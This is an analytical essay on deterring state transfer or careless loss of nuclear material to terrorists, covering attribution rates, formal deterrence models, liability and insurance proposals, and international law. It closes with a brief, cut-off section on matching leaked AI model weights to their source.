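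*Article Review 25* (Leah, 2013), a review of the work, reports that the database's researchers could identify the attacker only 40 to 45 per cent of the time overall, depending on how one codes the cases. But the rate rises steeply with the number of deaths. *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2013) gives the figure for the smallest attacks.

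| Attacks, 1998–2008 | Share traced to the perpetrators |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 deaths | 40% |
| 100 deaths or more | 73% |
| 10 deaths or more, on the soil of the United States or a major ally | 97% |

Lieber and Press think the rate rises because governments work harder to solve the worst attacks. A nuclear explosion in an American city would set off the largest investigation in history, so they expect the rate for such an attack to be at least as high as these figures.

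The 97 per cent figure represents 36 of only 37 attacks, according to *The Sham of All Fears*, Lieber and Press's blog post about the article. If those attacks were independent, the result would be statistically compatible with a true rate as low as about 86 per cent. Even that rate would be far higher than deterrence requires when the loss is twenty times the gain.

Lieber and Press also compare giving a bomb to terrorists with using it openly. A leader who did not fear retaliation could launch the weapon himself. Terrorists are useful to a leader only if they hide his part in the attack, so the danger comes from leaders whom retaliation would deter from an open strike but not from a secret one. If retaliation is certain after an open strike and has probability p after a secret one, such a leader's gain from the attack must be less than the loss from retaliation, L, but more than p × L.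 With p at 97 per cent, the gain would have to be between 97 and 100 per cent of the loss, and few leaders could be in that position.

However, the 97 per cent covers only identifying the group. If there is then an even chance that investigators also find the state and the victim punishes it, p falls to about 49 per cent, and a secret attack would tempt a leader whose gain was at least about half the loss. The argument therefore depends heavily on how easily investigators can identify the state once they know the group.

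### From the group to its sponsor

Lieber and Press think it would be simple to link the terrorist group to its state sponsor. A leader would have to trust the group to carry out a complicated operation and then keep the secret indefinitely, so he would choose an experienced group he had worked with for years. Intelligence agencies would probably already know about that relationship. In *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a short version of their argument published by the Belfer Center, they call it implausible that Pakistan would entrust its future to Hezbollah, which Iran sponsors, or that Iran would rely on the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba.

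The list of suspects is short. Few established groups have a state sponsor, and those that do typically have only one. Pakistan was the only state Lieber and Press found that both sponsored terrorism and had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. Some of their classifications are debatable. For example, they listed Iran as a sponsor of al-Qaeda, which Press called a close call. He said they had deliberately chosen the option that made their case harder to prove, since a group with more sponsors is harder to trace to any one of them.

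North Korea is missing from this short list, although Levi considered it the only nuclear state whose leaders might deliberately supply terrorists. It had nuclear weapons in 2013, but Lieber and Press did not count it among the sponsors of terrorism. If it sold a bomb for cash to a group it had never dealt with, investigators would find no long relationship to trace. They might still suspect North Korea because so few states could have supplied the bomb, but that would be weaker evidence than a record of meetings and payments. Selling to an unfamiliar group would also be risky for North Korea, which would have to trust the group's members not to talk if caught.

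Close ties to a terrorist group raise the risk by giving the state more opportunity to hand over a bomb, but lower it by making the transfer harder to hide. Levi thought that a nuclear-armed Iran would probably be more dangerous than North Korea because it had ties to several terrorist groups. Lieber and Press argued that the same ties would lead investigators straight to Tehran.

The bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people in December 1988, suggests that the step is not always simple. Investigators first suspected a Palestinian group with Syrian and Iranian connections, and nearly three years passed before the United States and Britain charged two Libyans. The case predates the decade that Lieber and Press studied, and intelligence agencies can now monitor far more communications. But the attack was very deadly and struck two countries with excellent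 investigators, and the best-known sponsors were still apparently the wrong suspects.

### Whether a nuclear attack would be different

Ordinary terrorism may be a poor guide because many groups want the public to know about their attacks, whereas a group working secretly for a nuclear state would have good reason to keep quiet. Press points out that the United States had firmly attributed the attacks of 11 September 2001 to al-Qaeda well before the group claimed responsibility. This shows that investigators can succeed without a claim, but it is only one case, and it is not clear from the percentages alone how many of the other attributions began with a claim.

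Investigators could also lack physical evidence, since a nuclear explosion would destroy much of what police usually collect. Lieber and Press reply that their confidence in attribution never depended on laboratory analysis. In past cases, governments identified terrorists through intercepted calls, computer surveillance, informants, tips from allies and what they call "bare-knuckled coercion". If they are right, the gaps in American sample collections matter less for deterrence than the debate in Washington suggests. They also argue that officials who complain about the state of nuclear forensics weaken deterrence by leading enemies to think that an anonymous attack is feasible.

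Levi also wants the United States to advertise its abilities by tracing even minor seizures of smuggled material and publicising the results. But he warns against boasting, because if the public thought that scientists could always name the source, a president would face enormous pressure to retaliate quickly, perhaps against the wrong country.

A divided government might not behave like the single leader in these calculations. A reader of the blog post reminded Press that some people in the Pakistani state had probably protected Osama bin Laden, and that the United States had done little to Pakistan in response. A government that had given terrorists a bomb might be able to blame a few expendable officers.

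Press answered by predicting that Iran's supreme leader would hang an adviser who proposed this. In this imagined plan, Hezbollah would destroy Tel Aviv and Haifa with two Iranian bombs, and Iran would then blame a rogue commander and rely on its enemies' sense of fairness.

Press is convincing about transfers that a government plans, but less so about officers who act alone. A faction may keep the whole gain while the rest of the country bears most of the loss, so a threat that would deter the head of state might not deter a colonel. Press accepts that a rogue commander could get a bomb if the Iranian regime collapsed, but treats this as a separate danger from deliberate transfer. The two are hard to separate for Pakistan, the one sponsor that Lieber and Press found with the means to supply a bomb, because outsiders often doubt how far its government controls its intelligence service.

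Other critics worry about leaders who do not weigh consequences at all. In a speech at West Point in June 2002, which Levi quoted two years later, President Bush warned of "unbalanced dictators" who might secretly arm terrorists. Lieber and Press reply that anyone so reckless would be just as likely to attack directly. Their argument applies to a leader who wants to destroy an enemy, but a government short of money may want only the payment, which a missile strike would not bring. Such a seller should be easier to deter, because even a very high price is small compared with losing power.

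The gain may be too small to tempt most leaders in any case. Leah asks why a government would give the weapon that confers the most power and prestige to a group it does not fully control, when it could influence the group more safely with rifles and rockets. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considers deliberate transfer so far-fetched that it sees the statistics as mostly confirming the obvious, and it worries more about theft.

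### Punishing a state that can hit back

Even if investigators identify the state responsible, someone still has to punish it. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2007) calls the prospects for deterrence "uncertain" and warns policymakers against relying heavily on attribution. It recommends a broad declaratory policy that leaves the American response ambiguous. Levi shares these doubts but thinks a vague threat would deter North Korea less than a clearer one.

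He argues that a US threat to retaliate only when certain of the source would do little to deter states, because certainty is so unlikely. He therefore wants the president to say openly that very strong but imperfect evidence could be enough to retaliate.

Levi also considers it extraordinarily unlikely that the United States could determine with certainty whether a country's leaders had authorised a transfer. Circumstances might help, since a transfer during a crisis is more likely to be deliberate than one in quiet times, but he would not base a policy on them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that investigators have a 70 per cent chance of tracing a North Korean bomb and then a 10 per cent chance of proving that the leadership sold it. If the president insists on that proof, p is 7 per cent, barely above the 5 per cent in the opening example, but it could be as high as 70 per cent if he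 does not.

Levi therefore recommends threatening to retaliate against North Korea whether or not its leaders approved the transfer, though he would privately tell them that incontrovertible proof of an unauthorised leak might count in their favour. This policy could lead the United States to attack a nuclear-armed country whose leaders had not approved the transfer. Levi accepts this risk only for North Korea and advises against making such threats to states like Russia and Pakistan.

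North Korea could also respond to punishment by attacking South Korea or Japan, whose governments would then press Washington for restraint. Levi suggests agreeing with both governments beforehand on what evidence would justify retaliation. He also advises the United States to use only conventional weapons against military and industrial targets and, most likely, to stop short of overthrowing the regime. North Korea's leaders might know where other bombs had gone, and they would have no reason to help find them if they expected to be overthrown anyway. He would make the punishment much lighter if police intercepted a bomb, to give the regime a reason to report a loss.

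A limited response is more believable but less frightening, so it raises p and lowers L in the condition for deterrence. If a limited strike would harm the regime a quarter as much as overthrow would, it is a better deterrent only if the regime considers it more than four times as likely. That may well be true of a nuclear-armed state, since an American president might refuse to order an invasion.

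Some of Levi's assumptions are out of date. In 2008 he thought the United States could trace North Korean material relatively well, because international inspectors had spent years at Yongbyon. But North Korea has shut inspectors out since 2009, and it now also enriches uranium, which is harder to trace than plutonium. It has since tested missiles with the range to reach the American mainland, so a president would now have to consider North Korean retaliation against American cities as well as Seoul and Tokyo.

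Delay could weaken the threat further. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024) note in *Can you have it both ways?* that investigators may eventually collect enough evidence to convince other countries, but that by then retaliation may no longer be practical or politically possible. The UN imposed sanctions on Libya over the Lockerbie bombing in 1992, more than three years after the attack, and Libya faced no military strike.

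Pischedda and colleagues also studied why an attacked country and outsiders can disagree about who is responsible even when they have the same information. They argue that anger makes people in the attacked country more certain and more eager to blame someone. They tested this in a survey experiment in which about 400 people each read a description of an invented terrorist attack. The results supported their explanation, but anger at an invented attack is only suggestive evidence of how governments would behave after a real one.

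An angry victim is more likely to punish a guilty state. But it may also punish an innocent state on weak evidence, so a state gains less by not transferring material. The allies whom Levi wants to consult would probably be less certain than Washington.

### When better detection weakens deterrence

The condition at the start involves one leader and one threat, but a nuclear investigation would have several suspects. What one of them does affects how guilty the others look. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) modeled this problem mathematically in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, mainly with cyberattacks in mind.

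In the model, several potential attackers face one defender. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack, and decides whether to take it. The defender then receives a signal, which may point to the right attacker, to the wrong one or to nobody. She benefits from punishing the culprit but pays a cost for punishing an innocent party. If the cost of a mistake is 1 and the benefit of retaliation is y, she retaliates against a suspect when

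y > the probability that the suspect is innocent

Potential attackers anticipate this. Each one attacks if its gain, divided by the harm retaliation would do to it, exceeds how much attacking raises its risk of retaliation. With a single suspect and no false alarms, this condition is equivalent to the earlier one.

When there are several possible attackers and one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after any attack and suspects the others less. The others then risk less by attacking, so they attack more often too. In the nuclear case, another supplier could escape suspicion because of North Korea's bad reputation, especially if scientists identified the source by elimination, as they did with Libya's uranium.

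Better detection can weaken deterrence. In a hypothetical example from Baliga and colleagues, Iran defends itself against Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of each country's attacks. It then improves its detectors and notices every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones appear to come from Saudi Arabia.

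| Invented example | Before | After better detection |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli attacks that Iran overlooks | 1 in 3 | None |
| Israeli attacks that look Saudi | None | 1 in 3 |
| Chance that an attack that looks Saudi is Saudi | 100% | 50% |
| Chance that an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli | 76% | 67% |
| Iran's response to attacks it notices | Retaliates against the apparent attacker | Never retaliates |
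| How often Israel takes an opportunity to attack | 80% | 100% |
| How often Saudi Arabia takes one | 50% | 100% |

Deterrence would fail first against Saudi Arabia and then against Israel. If both countries kept attacking at their old rates, an attack that looked Saudi would now have only a 38 per cent chance of being Saudi, so Iran would stop retaliating against Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia would then attack at every opportunity. Some of these attacks would look Israeli, so Iran's confidence in blaming Israel would fall from 76 to 62 per cent, below the 75 per cent it needs to retaliate. Iran would stop retaliating against Israel too, and Israel would attack whenever it could.

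This example could apply to smuggling, though not directly to the aftermath of a nuclear explosion, which nobody would overlook. If new detectors caught more plutonium that might be either Russian or Pakistani, each additional seizure could make it harder to blame either country with confidence. The detectors would still be worth having because they keep material away from terrorists, but they might not deter suppliers. Better detection weakens deterrence only when the newly detected cases are especially hard to attribute. Baliga and colleagues prove that, in their model, better detection always strengthens deterrence if it leaves the accuracy of identification unchanged.

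Waiting for perfect evidence can also weaken deterrence. In a second invented example, the United States faces one potential attacker, North Korea, and sometimes mistakenly detects a North Korean cyberattack. It then learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but finds it in just a quarter of North Korean attacks. When the code is missing, the United States now suspects a false alarm and retaliates less often. North Korea notices, and the probability that it attacks rises from 25 to 33 per cent. Finding an infallible marker in some of a country's plutonium might create the same problem if officials began to assume that unmarked plutonium probably came from elsewhere.

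The model also bears on how severely the United States should threaten to punish a supplier. In the model, a more destructive means of retaliation always strengthens deterrence, while a milder one can weaken it because a defender is tempted to use it when unsure who is guilty. This seems to count against Levi's limited strike, but Baliga and colleagues assume that retaliation is worthwhile once the defender knows who is guilty. Levi's main worry is that retaliating against a state with nuclear weapons may not be worthwhile even then. The model therefore cannot settle which punishment would work better against North Korea.

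Its results support Levi on another point. A defender who can commit to a policy in advance should retaliate more readily after some signals, but perhaps less readily when the evidence is especially ambiguous. The defender should also concentrate on the attackers who are easiest to deter, who are not necessarily the most aggressive. A separate, sharper warning about North Korean plutonium, which laboratories have a fair chance of recognising, fits this advice better than one sentence addressed to every government.

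### What the absence of a known transfer shows

No government is known to have given terrorists a nuclear weapon or the material for one. That was also true in the six decades before October 2006, when the United States warned North Korea against such a transfer. The warning cannot explain that earlier record, though a more general fear of retaliation might.

The record since then is only weak evidence of the warning's effect. Suppose the yearly chance of a North Korean transfer is 1 per cent without an effective threat and 0.1 per cent with one. The chance of twenty years without a transfer would then be 82 per cent in the first case and 98 per cent in the second. Someone who began by thinking the two cases equally likely should end up only about 55 per cent confident that the threat had worked.

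Twenty years is also a short period for judging how likely a transfer is. Even if the chance of a North Korean transfer were 14 per cent a year, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in that time. Including the long records of Britain or France would make the risk look much smaller, but their restraint is weak evidence of how North Korea will behave.

Forecasts of nuclear terrorism have the same problem. In 2004 the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison judged a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade more likely than not. In an article for NDU Press (2018), he asked whether that assessment had been wrong. It may have been, but even if the chance was 50 per cent per decade, there would be about a one-in-five chance of no attack between 2004 and 2026. Governments also secured material during those years, so the risk may have fallen because people took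 such warnings seriously.

A sale might also have gone undetected, particularly if the buyers failed to build a weapon or never used one. The absence of a nuclear explosion is much firmer evidence than the absence of a known sale, because governments can hide a sale.

The record is evidence against the claim that rogue states would pass on nuclear weapons as soon as they had them, but it doesn't show that the threat of punishment deters them. North Korea has been short of money for the past twenty years and, according to American officials, helped Syria build a reactor. Yet there is no public evidence that it has sold terrorists a bomb or the material for one. The reason may be fear of punishment, a shortage of customers it could trust, or a wish to keep scarce plutonium for its own weapons. Levi could not be confident that there was any line the regime would not cross "for the right price".

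## Should states answer for material stolen from them?

Thieves can steal plutonium even from a government that would never sell it to terrorists. In the Elcano Royal Institute's *Global Terrorism and Nuclear Proliferation after 9/11* (2011), Litwak judged that theft from badly secured sites, mainly in Russia and Pakistan, was a more likely route to a terrorist bomb than collaboration with a hostile state. Several American writers have therefore favored threatening careless governments as well as complicit ones. They disagree about how careless a government has to be to be held responsible and what should happen to it.

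### What would trigger punishment

In *Averting Nuclear Catastrophe* (2006), Robert Gallucci, the diplomat who negotiated the 1994 nuclear agreement between the United States and North Korea, proposed threatening retaliation against states that "may deliberately transfer or inadvertently leak" nuclear weapons or material to terrorists. He called this expanded deterrence. *After North Korea's bomb, present at the unraveling*, a column in Daily News Egypt, soon linked the idea to President Bush's warning of October 2006. But Bush had mentioned only transfers, while Gallucci's proposal also covers careless governments.

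The negligence doctrine comes from *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror*, published in the Nonproliferation Review in 2005. Under this doctrine, if investigators could tell whose material terrorists had used, the United States would retaliate against that state for failing to secure it. The article borrows from "negligent entrustment", a rule in American law that makes someone liable for handing a gun or a car to a person he knows to be incompetent. The comparison is rather loose, because a state whose material is stolen did not choose to hand it over and has at most failed to secure it.

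Graham Allison has used the phrase "nuclear accountability" for more than one rule, the harshest of which was for North Korea. In *Hold North Korea Accountable for Its Nuclear Arms*, Allison (2006) wanted Bush to announce that the explosion of any weapon of North Korean origin on American or allied territory would bring a "full retaliatory response". The rule would apply whether North Korea had sold the weapon or lost it. Allison took the quoted words from John F. Kennedy's warning to the Soviet Union over its missiles in Cuba. He repeated the demand a year later in *North Korean Nuclear Accountability Now*.

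Allison proposed milder treatment for other countries. In *Technology Review*'s "Nuclear Accountability" (2005), he expected a theft from a Russian or Pakistani arsenal to lead to a demand for an immediate worldwide lockdown of nuclear material, and he reserved retaliation for a state that had made and delivered the bomb or willingly sold it. In a 2011 foreword to Decker's *Before the First Bomb Goes Off*, he wanted consequences for any state that had "knowingly allowed" terrorists to acquire a weapon or material.

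| Proposal | What triggers punishment | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Gallucci's expanded deterrence | Deliberate transfer or an inadvertent leak | Retaliation |
| Negligence doctrine of 2005 | Failing to secure material that terrorists then use | Retaliation |
| Allison on North Korea, 2006–07 | Explosion of a weapon of North Korean origin | "Full retaliatory response" |
| Allison on states in general, 2011 | "Knowingly" allowing terrorists to acquire weapons or material | From reparations to military retaliation |

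A rule based on origin can punish the wrong government. In 2002 a joint operation removed 48.4 kilograms of HEU, enough for one simple bomb, from a research reactor at Vinca in Yugoslavia and took it to Russia. The Soviet Union had supplied the material. If thieves had stolen it before the operation, laboratory analysis would have pointed to Russia, although Yugoslavia had custody of it.

Some politicians and officials have also wanted to punish neglect. Joe Biden, then a senator, wrote in May 2007 that the United States should hold accountable any country that contributed to a nuclear attack by "willfully neglecting its responsibility" to secure its weapons or material. Levi quotes this as evidence that the idea had bipartisan support. In *The New Deterrence*, in the Washington Examiner, Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's policy chief, welcomed Stephen Hadley's 2008 warning and read its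 word "enabling" as extending the threat to "complicity and perhaps even negligence". Colby thought the high stakes made this stricter standard reasonable, and compared it to quarantines and to European laws that oblige bystanders to help.

Words like "knowingly" and "wilfully" make the threat fairer but harder to use, because accusers would have to prove what ministers knew about the state of their stores. Without those words, the threat may be carried out against a government whose material was stolen despite reasonable care.

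### Why carelessness is harder to deter than a sale

A threat can directly influence a state's decision to sell a bomb. But poor security often results from a failure to make decisions, such as whether to replace a broken alarm.

To work out how much a threat adds, let p0 be the yearly chance of theft with present security, and p1 the chance with better security. Let q be the chance that other states hold the government to account after a theft, and L the penalty. A government that does nothing expects to lose p0 × q × L a year. If it improves security, it expects to lose p1 × q × L plus the cost of the improvement. The threat therefore justifies the improvement only if

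(p0 − p1) × q × L > the yearly cost of better security

Suppose, with invented numbers, that better security would cut the yearly chance of theft from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. If q is 0.3 and the penalty is $10 billion, the threat justifies spending up to

(0.01 − 0.002) × 0.3 × $10 billion = $24 million a year

A government considering a sale would face the same q and L, but its decision would raise the chance of a loss from zero to 100 percent. The threat would then be worth $3 billion as a reason not to sell, 125 times what it is worth as a reason to buy better locks.

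Still, $24 million a year could pay for a lot at a small site. The Vinca operation cost about $7.5 million, according to *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror*, including $5 million that a private foundation gave for dealing with used fuel. But the $24 million figure, which rests on invented numbers, is too high because it assumes that the penalty follows a theft. The negligence doctrine would impose the penalty only after terrorists had used the material. If one theft in twenty led to an explosion, the threat would justify spending only $1.2 million a year.

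The government's own estimate of the risk matters too. If ministers trust their guards and put both chances of theft at a tenth of their true value, the $24 million falls to $2.4 million. The governments with the worst security may well be the most confident, because staff at a store without a proper inventory rarely report anything missing.

A threat may also add little to fears that a government already has. Levi argues that Russia and Pakistan have more to fear from a stolen bomb than from American punishment, since terrorists might use it in Moscow or Islamabad. By the same arithmetic, if a government thought that one theft in ten would end in the destruction of its own capital, at a cost of $1 trillion, better security would be worth $800 million a year to it without any foreign threat. The threat would add another $24 million, which is unlikely to persuade a government that was not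 already persuaded by the $800 million.

This argument is weaker for countries that have vulnerable material but no serious terrorist threat at home. Levi gives Georgia and Kazakhstan as examples, but thinks such countries are usually willing to cooperate with the United States anyway.

Punishing bad security before anything is stolen would give a government a more immediate reason to improve, because it could expect to face these penalties, though small, while still in office. If inspectors had an 80 per cent chance each year of finding a badly guarded site, a fine of $30 million would give the government the same incentive as the $10 billion penalty, provided that better security would let it avoid the fine. Levi suggests using ordinary diplomacy in a similar way. The United States could make sales of sensitive nuclear technology to Russia, or of arms to Pakistan, conditional on good security.

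### Retaliation or a bill for damages

Levi considers it implausible that the United States would attack Russia because terrorists had stolen Russian uranium. Economic and political penalties are more believable but weaker. Western countries have imposed heavy sanctions on Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so a threat of more sanctions is probably less effective than it was when he wrote in 2008.

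Debra Decker, a researcher at Harvard's Belfer Center, proposed in *Who Pays When the Bomb Goes Off?* (Foreign Policy, 2006) that careless states should pay money instead. She wanted every country with nuclear facilities, including the United States, to be liable for harm done with its stray material. She recognised that the sums would be enormous and suggested that a state could pay over time.

Her main precedent is Libya's compensation for the Lockerbie bombing. It shows that a state may pay victims of terrorism, but only under unusual conditions. Libya was accused of carrying out the attack, not of guarding explosives badly, and it paid after years of sanctions because it wanted normal relations with the West. A country with nuclear weapons and a Security Council veto would be much harder to pressure into paying.

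Decker later suggested several ways to collect the money. States could agree in advance to freeze a culprit's assets, or to divert its arms purchases into a reparations fund. They could tax fissile material or require its owners to buy insurance, which would probably cost more for badly guarded stocks.

Insurance is the most promising of these ideas because it replaces a large but unlikely penalty with an annual premium. In the invented case, an insurer that charged only for the expected penalty would charge $30 million a year before the improvement and $6 million after it. The saving is the same $24 million as before, but it would now appear in every annual budget, and a finance minister could want it without believing that nuclear terrorism is a real threat. However, the insurer would have to inspect the store, which a state might allow at a research reactor but almost certainly not at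 a warhead depot.

### Punishing the victim of a theft

Retaliating against a state because its material was stolen would mostly harm people who had neither stolen nor guarded it. *Pakistan and the prospects for nuclear terrorism*, written after Benazir Bhutto's assassination in December 2007, calls a nuclear strike for this reason obviously immoral. It also objects that a state's leaders need not have chosen to be negligent, and notes that people at American nuclear weapons plants have sometimes slept on the job.

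The article also argues that the doctrine could encourage terrorists. A group that wanted to radicalise Muslims around the world might welcome an American nuclear strike on Pakistan, and could provoke one by stealing Pakistani uranium. This is a guess about the group's reasoning, but it fits the White House's view that some terrorists may welcome retaliation. The problem is much smaller if the penalty is financial, such as an insurance premium, because that would radicalise few people.

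Decker proposes agreed standards to answer the charge of unfairness. Governments would settle in advance what fences, inventories and staff checks a storage site should have, and richer countries would help those that couldn't afford them. A government that still fell short would be guilty of wilful negligence, while one that had met the standard could use its compliance as a defence. The penalty would also depend on how certain the evidence was and how dangerous the material was, so losing uranium enriched to 85 per cent could bring a heavier penalty than losing the same amount at 20 per cent.

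Standards would make fault easier to judge, because an auditor can check whether an alarm works but not what a minister intended. Making compliance a complete defence would also slightly strengthen the incentive to improve security. In the invented case, a government that met the standard would avoid its entire expected penalty of $30 million a year, not just the $24 million that better security saves by preventing thefts.

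It is less clear who would check whether states met the standard. Decker suggests that the IAEA could set and monitor security standards by reading its existing safety powers broadly, but she sees a conflict of interest, because the agency would be judging its own advice if a country followed it and still lost material. Countries with nuclear weapons would also be reluctant to let international inspectors into their warhead stores. Most of the world's HEU is in military hands, so for most of it, outsiders could not check a government's claim to have met the standard.

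### What a government does after a theft

The threat of punishment could do the most damage in the first days after a theft, when other countries need to know what is missing. According to Levi, a government that expects punishment can escape it only if nobody traces the material, and reporting the theft would reveal where it came from.

Suppose a government discovers a theft. If it keeps quiet, there is a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack and a 30 per cent chance that investigators would then trace the material, so its risk of punishment is 6 per cent. If it reports the theft, an international search halves the chance of an attack to 10 per cent, but everyone would know where the material came from, so its risk of punishment is also 10 per cent. The government is therefore less likely to be punished if it stays silent, although its silence doubles the danger to everyone else.

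Leniency or better forensics could change that choice. In this example, the government would do better to report if doing so cut its penalty to less than 60 per cent of the full amount. If investigators had a 70 per cent chance of tracing the material, silence would carry a 14 per cent risk of punishment, and the government would do better to report even without leniency. Levi similarly argued for treating North Korea differently because he thought its material was easier to trace than Russia's or Pakistan's.

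For other states, Levi wants the United States to promise that no government will suffer for reporting a theft. US allies would have to make the same promise, since Russia might stay silent if it feared punishment by France. Levi also considers punishing only governments that fail to report thefts, but rejects this because outsiders would find it very hard to establish whether senior officials had known.

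Decker thinks punishment and cooperation can go together. She compares a careless state to a murder suspect who escapes the death penalty by revealing where other victims are buried. A government could likewise earn a lighter penalty by helping to find a second bomb. But the government, unlike the suspect, could not rely on a court to honour the bargain. It would depend on an American president who had perhaps just lost a city, and whose voters would not care much what diplomats had promised.

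Decker has no good example of states confessing to violations in return for leniency. She otherwise uses the World Trade Organization as her model of a working penalty system, but she points out that cases there begin when one member accuses another. She calls for more research on what leads states to admit fault. Her case for leniency therefore rests mostly on how individuals behave under domestic law.

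However, if a government knows that it can report a theft without being punished, the threat of punishment no longer gives it a reason to prevent one. Penalties for failing inspections would avoid this problem, since they would apply whether or not anything had been stolen.

Some governments may not know that material is missing. In 2006 Decker cited an IAEA estimate that 80 per cent of seizures of nuclear material matched no recorded theft. Some of those losses may have been concealed, but others had probably gone unnoticed. Punishing governments for losses could make this worse, because those that fear what a careful inventory might show would have a reason not to take one. Governments also conceal information without any threat of punishment. IAEA officials told Decker that governments had sometimes seized smuggled material without promptly telling the agency, which learned of the seizures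 from the press.

Fear of blame could also reduce cooperation before a theft. Foreign experts who come to improve security at a storage site may learn about the material there. Levi warns that a government would be less willing to let them in if the United States might use that information to trace a bomb and retaliate. The same fear makes states reluctant to hand over samples of their material.

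### What help has achieved

Offering governments money and equipment has a better record than threatening them. Litwak reports that the number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 by the end of 2015, during the Obama administration's Nuclear Security Summits. Eight countries therefore no longer had any such material to steal. These were probably among the easier cases, since none of the nuclear-armed states gave up its stocks.

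A report from Harvard's Belfer Center found that security in Russia had improved drastically after the Cold War and rated the risk of theft there as moderate. It also described the risk as rising, partly because most cooperation with the United States had ended. Even at its height, that cooperation had gaps. *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* notes that the United States would not improve security at operational Russian weapons sites, because Russia could use them to attack America. Levi described cooperation with Pakistan as limited.

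Russia ended most of the joint work even though the United States had not adopted a negligence doctrine. This weakens one of Levi's arguments for relying on cooperation, because it shows that avoiding threats against careless states is not enough to keep a partner. The record is not a fair test of such threats, however, because the United States never clearly made any.

Cooperation also spares the state holding the material the cost of making it safe. At Vinca, the United States paid Yugoslavia $720,000 to give up the fresh uranium, and paid Russia to transport and dilute it. A government that expects such offers may put off improvements it could afford. But the sums were tiny compared with the harm a bomb could do, so this risk seems a poor reason to stop paying.

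*Mutually Assured Support* proposes a broader form of cooperation, in which countries would promise to mobilise fully in support of any member that suffered a nuclear terrorist attack. Members would also have to make preparations that reduce the threat. An attacked country might then be less tempted to retaliate before it knew who was responsible. But the promise would not by itself make nuclear sites in Pakistan more secure.

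### What the law already requires

States already have legal duties to guard nuclear material. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its Articles on State Responsibility. *International Tribunal for the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Hayes and Colangelo, 2019) cites the first article, under which a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits. The state must stop the act and repair the harm. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts often treat them as a statement of existing law.

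Under these rules, a state is not normally responsible for what private thieves do, but it can be responsible for failing to stop them if that failure breaches a duty. One such duty is due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent its territory or assets from being used to harm other states.

The best-known case began in October 1946, when two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel and more than 40 sailors died. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible without deciding who had laid the mines. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines because it watched the channel closely, and that it had failed to warn the ships. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

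The judgment would help an accuser in a nuclear case. The court accepted that a state's control over its territory can make direct proof impossible for outsiders, so it allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. A state that holds nuclear material similarly controls the guards' logs and inventories. But the court also said that control alone did not prove knowledge. A government that did not know its uranium was at risk would have a better defence than Albania had.

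Victims may also struggle to win compensation. In 2007 the same court found that Serbia had failed in its duty to try to prevent the Srebrenica genocide, but it awarded no money because Bosnia had not shown that action by Serbia would have averted the genocide. The victims of a nuclear theft might likewise have to show that better security would have stopped the thieves. In the invented case, better security would have prevented 80 per cent of thefts, and it is unclear whether a judge would accept that as sufficient proof.

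The law does not support military retaliation for carelessness. An injured state may respond with proportionate countermeasures, such as suspending its obligations under a trade agreement, but the Articles exclude force. Decker suggests that states could invoke their right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That right depends on an armed attack, and poor security at a store hardly qualifies as one. An attacked country might claim a right to seize loose weapons that their owner could not control, but the purpose would be to prevent another explosion rather than to punish the owner.

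Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, is more specific. It obliges all UN members to develop "appropriate effective" measures to account for and physically protect nuclear weapons and related materials. It does not define those words or set penalties. A committee keeps a table of the laws each country has adopted, but Decker observes that the table records whether a law exists, not how well the law works. She hoped the table might become a standard of conduct, although the committee says it is not one.

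The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material originally dealt mainly with civilian material in international transport. A 2005 amendment extended the protection duties to storage and use within a country and to nuclear facilities, but the convention still does not cover military material. In 2011 Decker counted 45 acceptances of the amendment and calculated that it needed 51 more, and it came into force in May 2016. The convention also requires a country to tell other states that appear to be affected by a theft, so the reporting that Levi wants to encourage is already a legal duty for its members.

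| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it cover military material? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on State Responsibility | All states, where the Articles reflect customary law | Yes | The injured state, through claims and countermeasures without force |
| Due diligence | All states, through customary law | Yes | The injured state; the International Court of Justice if both sides accept its jurisdiction |
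| Resolution 1540 | All UN members | Yes | The Security Council; its committee can only review and assist |
| Amended physical protection convention | States that have accepted the amendment | No | Each state's own regulator; arbitration or the court, unless a state has opted out |

Pakistan has opted out of the convention's procedure for settling disputes. Russia and the United States can veto action by the Security Council, including enforcement of a judgment of the International Court of Justice. A weaker state can also refuse to pay. The court ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000 in the Corfu Channel case, but Albania did not settle until the 1990s.

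Morgan, in *Non-State Actors, Nuclear Next Use, and Deterrence*, contrasts legal duties of this kind with Cold War deterrence, which assumed that no authority stood above states. The duties do differ from deterrence in this way, but their enforcement does not yet. In 2011, Decker proposed that the United States and Russia, as the largest owners of fissile material, lead a group of willing states in agreeing on penalties beforehand, so they would not need a new Security Council decision after each theft. The proposal was optimistic even then, because it would have required both governments to accept potentially huge bills for their own mistakes.

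## Tracing leaked AI model weights to their source

Holding a company responsible for harm done with its stolen AI model would raise much the same questions as a theft of plutonium. Investigators would have to establish which model a file contains, who lost it, and whether anyone used it to do the harm. They can often identify the model more reliably than a laboratory can identify uranium, but they may be unable to show that anyone used it.

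### Matching a file to a model

Weights are a long list of numbers in a file. If nobody has changed a leaked file, its checksum, a short value calculated from those numbers, will match the checksum of the original. A match means that the two files are identical, whereas uranium never matches a reference sample so exactly.

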